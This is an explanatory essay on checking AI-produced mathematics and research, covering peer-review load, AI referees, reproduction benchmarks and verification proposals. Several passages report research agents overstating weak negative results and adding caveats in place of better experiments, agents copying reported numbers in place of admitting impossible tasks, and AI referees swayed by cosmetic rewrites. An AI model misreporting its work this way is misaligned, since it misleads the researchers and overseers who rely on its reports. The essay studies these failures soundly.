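The objection to the proof is that it confirms the Riemann hypothesis, which hardly anyone had doubted, without making clear why it is true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," the Oxford number theorist James Maynard told the *New York Times*. He was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but found it slightly unsatisfying. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. If nobody can find such an idea in the proof's 17 million lines, mathematicians will have a proof but not the insight they wanted more. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

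Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, agrees that understanding is the goal but defends the release. In a blog post that Hindustan Times quotes, he wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that now "the work on RH can begin". He compared Alpöge to someone who takes the right volume off the shelf in a library of all possible books without claiming to have written it.

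Calegari seems right that releasing the proof did not harm that work. Mathematicians looking for an explanation are better off knowing that the file contains a valid argument, and they had made some progress by the end of November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had circulated a draft explaining the methods. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. Alpöge himself said the code was "full of garbage" and expected most of the argument to prove unnecessary.

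OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. To do that, he had to understand which steps mattered. A human author usually knows this from months of failed attempts, and it shapes how she writes the paper. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. A reader of machine-written Lean code gets none of it and has to reconstruct it.

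A certificate is more useful when the result is surprising. In October OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that there is a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true and had built other results on it. If the disproof is correct, they need to know right away, even if it takes years to understand why.

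Somebody still has to write the explanations. At the Royal Society, Buzzard said the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job. Alpöge has promised to write his proof up properly, but no company has committed to doing this for hundreds of results. Outsiders who take it on may lack the tools that produced the proofs. In *Getting Access*, Woit reports hearing that some physicists at an invitation-only workshop refused to discuss ideas in front of people connected to the AI companies. They feared the companies would take the ideas and pursue them with better models than academics could use.

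## What happens to checking when AI systems produce empirical research?

A proof assistant checks the thousandth proof as strictly as the first. No program can do this for a claim about people, cells or the behaviour of a language model, because much of the evidence is outside the paper. Someone still has to check how the researchers got their data and whether the effect would appear again. Refereeing a paper takes hours, and replicating it may take months.

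Until recently, writing a plausible paper was slow. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes one system that wrote complete machine-learning papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If three referees each spent two hours on every paper, refereeing those 100 would take 600 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, refereeing a $15 paper would cost $300.

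Journals can't easily find more referees. Suppose the referees in one field write 3,000 reports a year, enough for three on each of 1,000 papers. If submissions double to 2,000, the average falls to one and a half, so half the papers might get two referees and the other half one. At the detection rate in the BMJ's largest experiment with planted errors, three independent referees would together find about 64% of a paper's major errors. With half the papers getting two referees and half getting one, the average would fall to about 39%. Editors could insist on three referees for every paper, but then authors would wait longer. *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes the same choice between longer delays and lower standards at journals whose reviewing capacity is fixed.

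Good writing also used to be some evidence that an author had done the work carefully. In an invented example, a journal receives 100 careful studies and 100 careless ones. Ninety of the careful papers and 20 of the careless ones are well written, so 82% of the well-written papers are careful. If AI polishes all 200, the share falls to 50%, and the writing no longer helps an editor tell them apart. If easier writing also triples the number of careless papers, the share falls to 25%.

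### One journal's submissions

The editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed 6,957 of its first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026 (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *More Versus Better*). The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so authors could use it for about half of the earlier period, and the comparison doesn't cleanly separate submissions from before and after its release.

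The editors ran the submissions' abstracts through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. In an independent test in 2025, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI-written ones. It may do worse on text from newer models. Its score also covers only the writing, not the research behind it. If a researcher let an AI system do a careless analysis and then described it in her own words, her abstract would get a low score. An AI-written abstract would get a high score even if it reported a year of the researcher's own fieldwork.

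Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth to AI, because submissions with little or no AI writing fell while every other kind rose. But some authors would have submitted a paper anyway and only changed how they wrote it, and the detector can't distinguish those papers from ones that would not exist without AI. A comparison between business schools gives better evidence. After an influential ranking of schools by publications appeared in 2005, some schools began publishing much more in the journals it counted. After ChatGPT's release, those schools increased their submissions more than similar schools that had not responded to the ranking, and the whole difference was in papers with signs of AI writing. This suggests AI increased the number of papers most where researchers had the strongest reasons to produce more.

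The extra papers were not, on the whole, good ones. After ChatGPT's release, the outcomes at the journal were:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Heavy use of AI may not have made these papers worse, since authors with weaker papers may use AI more. When Gartenberg's team compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant relationship with the editors' decisions. Abstracts with high scores were also harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, so editors could still tell a good deal from the writing.

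The journal's standards seem to have held, since nearly all the articles it has published still show little AI writing in their abstracts, but maintaining them took many more editors. The number of deputy editors, who decide which papers go further, rose from six to eleven, and the number of active senior editors doubled to about 60. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Most of them are volunteers, so the papers that AI has made easier to write are taking up more of other researchers' time.

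### Reviews and references

Referees use AI too. By early 2026, more than 30% of the reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each referee's usual habits, and found that those with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. The amount of AI writing in a paper's reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected it. The editors may have ignored the AI-written reviews, but if an editor ignores one of three reviews, the paper has in effect had only two referees.

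Conferences in AI research are under more strain. AAAI, one of the largest, received about 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting, roughly twice as many as the year before. The field is growing quickly, so AI writing can't account for all of the increase. In November 2025 Pangram's makers ran their detector on about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and estimated that AI had written 21% of them entirely. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, people wrote fewer than 80 of the roughly 15,900 flagged reviews. However, the company sells the detector, and the *Organization Science* figures depend on the same program, so the two sets of results are not independent checks of each other.

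An editor who isn't told how the referee produced such a review will count it as an expert's judgement, even if the expert never read the paper.

In January 2026 GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers from 2025 that it had scanned. The conference correctly replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. Only about 1% of the scanned papers were affected. But a misprint copied from someone else's list still refers to a real paper, and a referee could have discovered with a minute's search that these references did not. All of the papers had passed peer review, so apparently either no referee looked up the invented references or those who did failed to get them removed.

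### Research that AI systems did themselves

In the cases so far, people may have done the research and used AI to write about it. Developers have built AI agents to do the research as well. These agents are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers written by its system The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. The organizers had agreed to this, and the referees knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as arranged. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does. Sakana's staff had chosen the three papers from a larger number, and they judged none of them good enough for the main conference.

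*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that acceptance by referees is weak evidence about an AI system that produces research. Referees disagree a great deal, and a developer can submit many papers that cost little to produce and mention only the ones accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

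A better test is to check a system's claims one at a time. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in late 2025, works on a research question for up to 12 hours, reading papers and analysing data, and then writes a report in which each statement links to the code or paper behind it. In an audit the developers published with the system, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. They accepted 47 of the 55 statements based on data analysis and 23 of the 28 based on published papers, but only 11 of the 19 that combined evidence into an interpretation. The last group is small, but readers are most likely to repeat statements of that kind.

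An accuracy of 79.4% may be good enough for someone looking for ideas to test, but it is much less useful for someone who wants to rely on the report. If a conclusion needs four such statements to be right, and their errors are unrelated, it will hold only about 40% of the time. A person has to follow the links to find the mistakes.

Kirgis's team ran a harder test. Two groups of researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. The team gave each group's research question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. The agents could use the internet, but the answers weren't online. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

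They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming without help and started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested the ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, found nothing, and presented this as a substantial negative finding. Such small tests gave only weak evidence against the ideas, but someone who read only the abstract could have concluded that the ideas were wrong.

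Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, those systems never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments, so each round made the paper sound more careful without strengthening its evidence.

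This study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The team repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. Each grader needed days for a thorough review, after months of work on the same question, and no conference could find enough referees with that background for 29,000 papers.

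### Safety research with a score

Other AI-produced research is easier to check because someone has already built a test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to do research in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each agent worked on one of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents tried different ways of training a target model further and used public benchmarks to measure whether it behaved better.

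A high score on a benchmark doesn't prove that an agent has fixed the problem, because the model might have learned to be honest only about the kinds of question in the benchmark. Chen's team therefore tested the agents' methods on a benchmark held back from the search, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. The improvements carried over to all three.

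These tests are less independent than they look. Anthropic created both Claude and Petri, the tool that Chen's team used for the longer conversations. In Petri, one AI model questions another and a third scores the transcript. If Claude models do the research, the questioning and the scoring, a weakness they share could affect all three, as the faulty antibody affected the work of two laboratories. An AI developer would also like the result to be true, because it suggests that today's models can help make later ones safe.

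Outsiders can check much of this work because the code and benchmarks are public. They can apply the agents' methods to the same target model and repeat the measurements. For a stronger test, they could write new questions about deception that no agent has seen and have people score the answers. They can't examine how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, though, and if they ran the agents again, they might get different methods. If Anthropic withdrew the model, outsiders could no longer retest the claim that Opus 4.8 can do this research, but they could still test the methods it had found.

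Chen's team chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. The paper contrasts them with problems where success is hard to define, such as supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. If developers mostly automate the research that is easiest to score, good results there will reveal little about research that is harder to score.

All these studies of AI ran entirely on computers. In most sciences, someone also has to grow the cells or wait for time on a telescope. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines AI that is better and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. He agrees that such AI would help with checking, but argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has an interest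 in large facilities staying important, but that doesn't weaken his point about measurements.

### Who answers for the result?

In Hardwig's account, a scientist can rely on evidence she hasn't seen because she trusts the person who has it. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that such accounts don't cover science that depends on AI.

Her argument starts from a distinction between trust and reliance. A climber relies on a rope and may be disappointed if it breaks, but only a person can betray her. Scientists need to trust colleagues in this stronger sense, because a colleague could cheat or cut corners without their noticing. With ordinary instruments, a biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the engineers who do, and they can take responsibility for it.

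Koskinen thinks this chain breaks with many machine-learning systems because they are *essentially opaque*, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Their calculations are so fast and complex that no human could follow every step that matters. Even the developers can't, so nobody understands the system well enough to vouch for it.

Koskinen's main examples are simulations and programs that classify images. In one experiment, researchers printed a small sticker that made such programs label almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would notice if a program called a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. A program that sorts a million images must also classify borderline cases, which involves deciding which errors matter more, as Wilholt argued about human scientists. Koskinen argues that nobody can take informed responsibility for those choices if nobody knows how the program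 made them. She accepts that this opacity does no harm when AI only suggests an idea and people test it by other means.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that this sets too high a standard for taking responsibility. The law commonly holds parents responsible for damage a three-year-old causes, although no parent understands everything that happens in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, they couldn't be responsible even for their own conclusions. Peters proposes that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and gives reliable results. He also warns that Koskinen's view would give AI companies an excuse to disown their products' mistakes.

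Koskinen replied to Peters that someone must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind each classification. Peters answered in *Living with Uncertainty* that a person's explanation may not give the real cause of her judgement. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the relevant region and cite her training and past accuracy. Software can produce similar reasons for an AI system's output, and developers can test them, for instance by hiding the region the software highlights and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Peters suggests that trust should come in degrees.

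*Of opaque oracles*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. The system predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020 the organizers of a regular contest tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, and most of its predictions were very close. Biologists can therefore rely on it without understanding its calculations, provided they can trust the people who tested it. On this view, people still need to trust one another, but that trust can rest on the tests instead of on anyone's understanding of the system.

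This reply is convincing for AlphaFold2, which makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly, so a good record on some proteins is evidence about others. It is less convincing for a research agent, which may answer each question only once and in a different way each time. But an agent can leave behind code, data and a record of what it tried, and someone can check these without understanding the model, much as a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof regardless of who found it. The bigger difficulty for empirical research is therefore whether anyone has checked them.

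People who publish an AI system's results can take responsibility in Peters's sense only if they have monitored and tested the system. Putting their names on the paper isn't enough if, like most of the Surgisphere authors, they have never seen the data. Someone supervising the system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours would have had about 2.3 hours to check each paper's code, data and references, even without sleeping. DeBardeleben points out that an institution can't hold an AI agent to account as it can a person, so letting an agent run an experiment doesn't make the agent responsible for it. A laboratory that wants others to rely on its AI-written papers would have to publish them no faster than its staff can check them, or label those nobody has checked.

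## Can AI systems do the checking?

A laboratory loses much of the speed that AI offers if people have to check every AI-written paper. It could publish faster if AI systems did some of the checking. AI systems already rerun other people's code well, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a paper is right.

### Rerunning the code

In CORE-Bench, a test that Princeton researchers released in 2024, an AI agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to answer questions about the results. At the hardest level the agent gets no set-up instructions beyond the authors' notes, so it has to work out what software the code needs, install it and run everything. The best agent in 2024 solved about a fifth of the tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) put the best score at 51.1%. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then ran a newer Claude model inside Claude Code,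 Anthropic's programming tool. It did so well that the problem was declared solved on the test's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

The high scores also drew attention to faults in the test. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through logs of the agents' work and found 15 errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks that an agent could solve without a proper reproduction, for instance by reading the answer from a results file already in the folder. The best agent still solved all 39 tasks in a corrected set. Five agents were right 93% of the time on average, but they put their confidence at 32%, and that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

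CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its designers knew would run. Most papers are harder to check. The SCORE team could obtain the original data for only about a quarter of the papers in its sample. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, an agent reproduced 20 of 33 biomedical papers, and it did much better when the data and code were accessible.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

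Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents always did this when they had only the files. When the team also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63.3%, because agents that could see the reported number tended to copy it. Having the paper raised Claude Code's overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Someone using an agent to check a paper should therefore hide the reported results until the agent has finished.

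Agents can also help people reproduce results. In a small randomized experiment by Nadgir's team, people took less than half as long to reproduce a paper's results when they worked with an agent. In a fifth of the sessions without an agent, people hadn't finished when they reached the three-hour limit.

The Institute for Replication, which runs replication games, got a less favourable result with the chatbots of 2024. Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported in 2025 that the institute had randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which either worked without AI, used it as an assistant, or only guided an AI system that did the work. The first two groups reproduced results about equally often. The AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than the human-only teams', but this figure is out of date because agents have improved so much since then. The human-only teams also found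 about 0.7 more major errors per team than the AI-assisted teams. That gap may persist with newer systems if people look less closely when a machine is helping them.

### Rebuilding a study from its description

In a harder version of the task, the agent has to write its own code from the paper's text. This is a more independent check, because new code is unlikely to repeat an error in the original code.

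PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The top agent scored 27% and human experts 41%, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. On ReplicationBench, a similar test from late 2025 that uses astrophysics papers, the best models scored under 20%. Both results are older than the agents that solved CORE-Bench, so current agents would probably do better. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the paper may have left out something that nobody could guess.

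### Finding mistakes

Researchers at Google used an internal version of Gemini, the company's AI model, to check a mathematical argument in a preprint by the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. The preprint claimed to build a SNARG from a standard assumption, which would have been a major breakthrough. A SNARG is a very short certificate that lets someone confirm the result of a long computation without repeating it. The researchers told Gemini to write a review of the preprint, look for mistakes in the review, revise it, and then criticize and revise it again.

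The final review found a mismatch between the definition and the part of the construction that used random choices to produce short digests of proofs. The definition required certain digests to match for every random choice, but the construction only made them match with high probability. An attacker could search for one of the rare choices where they differed and use it to certify a false result.

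Two outside experts, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that the flaw was fatal and noted that the model had also raised less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev agreed about the flaw and added a warning in red to their preprint. They are also among the many co-authors of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, February 2026), which describes the episode. A success chosen for a collection of case studies is good evidence that a model can find a deep flaw, but it doesn't show how often a model would miss one or invent one.

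SPOT, a test that Guijin Son and colleagues published in 2025, measured how well AI models find errors in papers and avoid false alarms. It used 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to need a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, and newer models may do better. But Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, still cite false-positive rates as high as 35% for current systems.

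Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a fatal error. A tool catches 32 of them, but also raises a false alarm on 35% of the 950 sound papers, or about 332. Someone would have to examine about 364 papers to find the 32 errors the tool caught. Authors who run such a tool on their own drafts can dismiss a false alarm quickly because they know the work, but a referee might need hours to do so, or might believe it.

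### AI referees

The largest trial of AI refereeing took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. It examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticized its own draft review. It gave no scores, and people decided which papers to accept.

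*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 783 errors planted in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 63.9% of them, while a model with a single prompt caught 42.9%. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76%, and worst on errors in how papers presented their significance, at 45%. These rates are far higher than those of the referees in the BMJ's experiments, but the comparison is not fair. One language model planted the errors and another judged whether each review caught them, so the errors may have been of a kind that AI notices easily.

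The conference also received 5,834 survey responses about its reviews. Respondents thought the AI was better than people at identifying technical errors, but more likely to make them and to dwell on minor points. Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had raised something a person would have struggled to catch. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Kong and colleagues describe another study, in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals. The scientists found that the AI reviews were better than those of top human referees in some respects but had recurring weaknesses.

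AI referees are also easy to fool. Baumann's team took 60 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference and had language models rewrite them after seeing an AI review. The models ran no new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. The AI referees' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Clearer writing might deserve a slightly higher score, but most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding "may" or "robust", and some of the larger ones were interpretations that the results didn't support.

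Authors could rewrite a paper's style to raise its AI review scores without breaking any conference's rules. Style can sway people too, but a rewrite that impresses one referee may not impress the next, whereas the same rewrite raised scores from several AI models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that inflated AI reviews could push editors from rejection towards acceptance.

NeurIPS is running a better test of how referees should use AI for its 2026 conference. It randomly assigned willing referees to work without AI, with a chatbot they could use freely, or with more structured AI help. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which group each referee was in.

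### Checks that need new evidence

All of these checks start from a paper, its code or its data, which is enough to check a proof and sometimes to catch a fraud. A program could have spotted the made-up mileages in the insurance file, but researchers needed new participants to find out whether signing first makes people more honest.

Replications in biology also need a laboratory, although AI can help to plan them and automated equipment may do some of the work. Journals cannot yet replace replications with forecasts, because the automatic systems in SCORE were poor at predicting which claims would replicate. As rerunning code becomes cheap, replication will make up a larger share of the cost of checking.

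### Do many AI checks add up?

AI reviews cost so little that a journal could run ten on every paper. The extra nine would add little if they missed the same problems as the first.

Suppose a set of papers contains 1,000 errors, and each AI checker misses 20% of them, or 200. If the misses are unrelated, a second checker will miss 20% of those 200, leaving 40, or 4% of the total. A third checker will leave eight.

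Now suppose that 150 of the errors are invisible to every checker, because the checkers learned from the same texts or use the same methods. Each one still misses 200 errors in total, so it misses 50 of the other 850, or about 5.9%. The number that two checkers both miss is then

150 + 850 × 0.059² ≈ 153

or 15.3% of the total. A third checker lowers this to just over 150, and even a hundred checkers could not go below 150.

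A much weaker checker would help more than additional AI checkers if it missed different errors. The BMJ's referees found about 29% of the major errors in the first paper they read. A referee with the same detection rate, whose misses were unrelated to the AI's, would find 58 of the 200 errors that the first AI checker missed, leaving 142. Adding more AI checkers instead, however many, would leave more errors than that. A real referee would probably find fewer than 58, since some errors are hard for everyone to find.

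Researchers have measured how similar language models' mistakes are, though not yet in quite the form this calculation needs. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked randomly from the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Using one company's model to check another's may therefore be a less independent check than it seems.

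Baumann's team found something similar in reviews. AI referees' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI referees also repeated themselves. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. Two perfect referees would always agree, so agreement isn't bad in itself. To find out how many AI checks are worth paying for, someone would have to plant errors in papers and count the errors that several models all miss.

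Until then, a journal would do better to combine different kinds of check than to repeat one kind. Statcheck uses a fixed formula, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Rerunning a paper's code can expose mistakes that don't show in the text. A reader may know a fact that contradicts the data, as in the Surgisphere case.

### A map of the claims

Checkers could also do more if papers were easier to check. A referee has to work out the structure of a paper's argument from the prose before judging whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, proposes that authors publish this structure alongside the paper as a *blueprint*, a diagram in which claims, evidence and assumptions are separate items joined by arrows with labels such as "supports" or "contradicts". A referee can attach an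 objection to a single claim, and software can flag any claim the author has marked as supported if no arrow leads to it.

The idea comes from a tool that Lean users rely on to split a long proof into small pieces. Lean can check each piece, but in most sciences a person would have to judge whether each piece of evidence supports the claim.

A blueprint would have helped with the claim about beta amyloid in muscle. Authors who had to link every claim to its evidence would have found it harder to present a hypothesis about timing as a fact, because they had no data on timing. A blueprint would have helped less with the insurance study, where the made-up records would have appeared as evidence that clearly supported the claim.

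Ma acknowledges several weaknesses. Authors could hide the most doubtful step inside one large item, and a language model can invent a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Research that interprets texts or cultures may not fit the format. Whether blueprints save time is still largely untested. A blueprint that takes ten hours to make and saves each careful reader an hour needs more than ten such readers to save time overall, and many papers don't have that many.

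Earlier attempts at structured publishing stalled largely because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Ma expects AI to take over much of that work. But someone would then have to check that the blueprint matches the paper, because a machine translation can easily depart from the original, as OpenAI's Lean code for the fluid equations did.

### A record of the checks

Much checking already goes unrecorded, as when a reader works through a key step in a proof or runs the code and tells no one. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a shared record of these checks. Each entry would list the claim checked, the version of the paper, how thorough the check was, the evidence, and whether AI helped.

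Zong and Zhang grade the checks from 0 to 7. Noting that a paper is relevant to a topic is level 0, and checking one claim or citation is level 2. Running the authors' code is level 4, reproducing the analysis is level 5, and replicating the finding with new evidence is level 6. Successful use in later work is level 7. Keeping the levels separate prevents a hundred quick endorsements from outweighing one careful audit. Contributors would also record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, so the first opinion doesn't influence the rest.

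The system would suggest what to check next. For each possible check, it would multiply scores for the checker's expertise, the claim's uncertainty, its importance, how neglected it is, the checker's independence, and how much a check of that depth would add. It would divide the product by the expected cost. Running the same model on the same paper again would rank low because it adds little independence.

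Such a record could have exposed Jan Hendrik Schön sooner, because each laboratory that failed to repeat his experiments would have seen the other failures. An official looking up the signature study in 2019 might have found hundreds of citations but no replication.

But the record depends on people filling it in. Zong and Zhang want entries to count as citable research, which may persuade some people to contribute, though probably not a student who blames herself for a failed experiment. Critics could use pseudonyms, and only the organization running the record would know who they were. This would give them some protection, though a court might order the organization to reveal a name. The scores in the formula are also hard to estimate, as Isager's team found when it tried to rank studies for replication.

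AI could also flood the record with shallow entries. Zong and Zhang propose screening submissions and marking papers that no qualified person has evaluated, but screening also takes work. The ladder suits some fields better than others. A mathematician checking a proof has no new data to collect, so a level 3 audit may be the most thorough check possible.

### Who answers for acceptance?

Zong and Zhang think that even if AI becomes much better at checking, people must stay responsible for what enters the scientific record, because researchers and institutions have to be able to understand and contest the evidence.

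Another reason is that people have something to lose. For its 2026 meeting, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had some referees agree not to use language models. It hid marks in the papers they were reviewing to detect anyone who did, and rejected 497 papers submitted by referees who had broken the agreement. A conference can stop using a model, but it can't penalize the model in this way, because a model has no papers or career of its own.

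One could object that making someone answerable doesn't find errors. Human referees miss most planted errors, and an editor who has to sign off hundreds of AI reviews will read few of them closely. If a journal had measured how often an AI checker misses errors and raises false alarms, it could rely on the checker as biologists rely on AlphaFold2, and a signature from someone who hadn't read the paper would add nothing.

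This argument is strong for tasks with a right answer. If a journal has tested an agent on code with known results, including code that cannot run, it could let the agent reproduce papers without a person approving each one. Someone at the journal would still be responsible for choosing the agent and for retesting it when the developer changes the model.

The argument is weaker for deciding whether to accept a paper. That decision depends partly on whether the work is interesting and important, and Baumann and colleagues point out that there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality to test a referee against. An AI system therefore can't have a track record like AlphaFold2's. An author who thinks the decision was wrong also needs someone who can give reasons for it and has the authority to change it.
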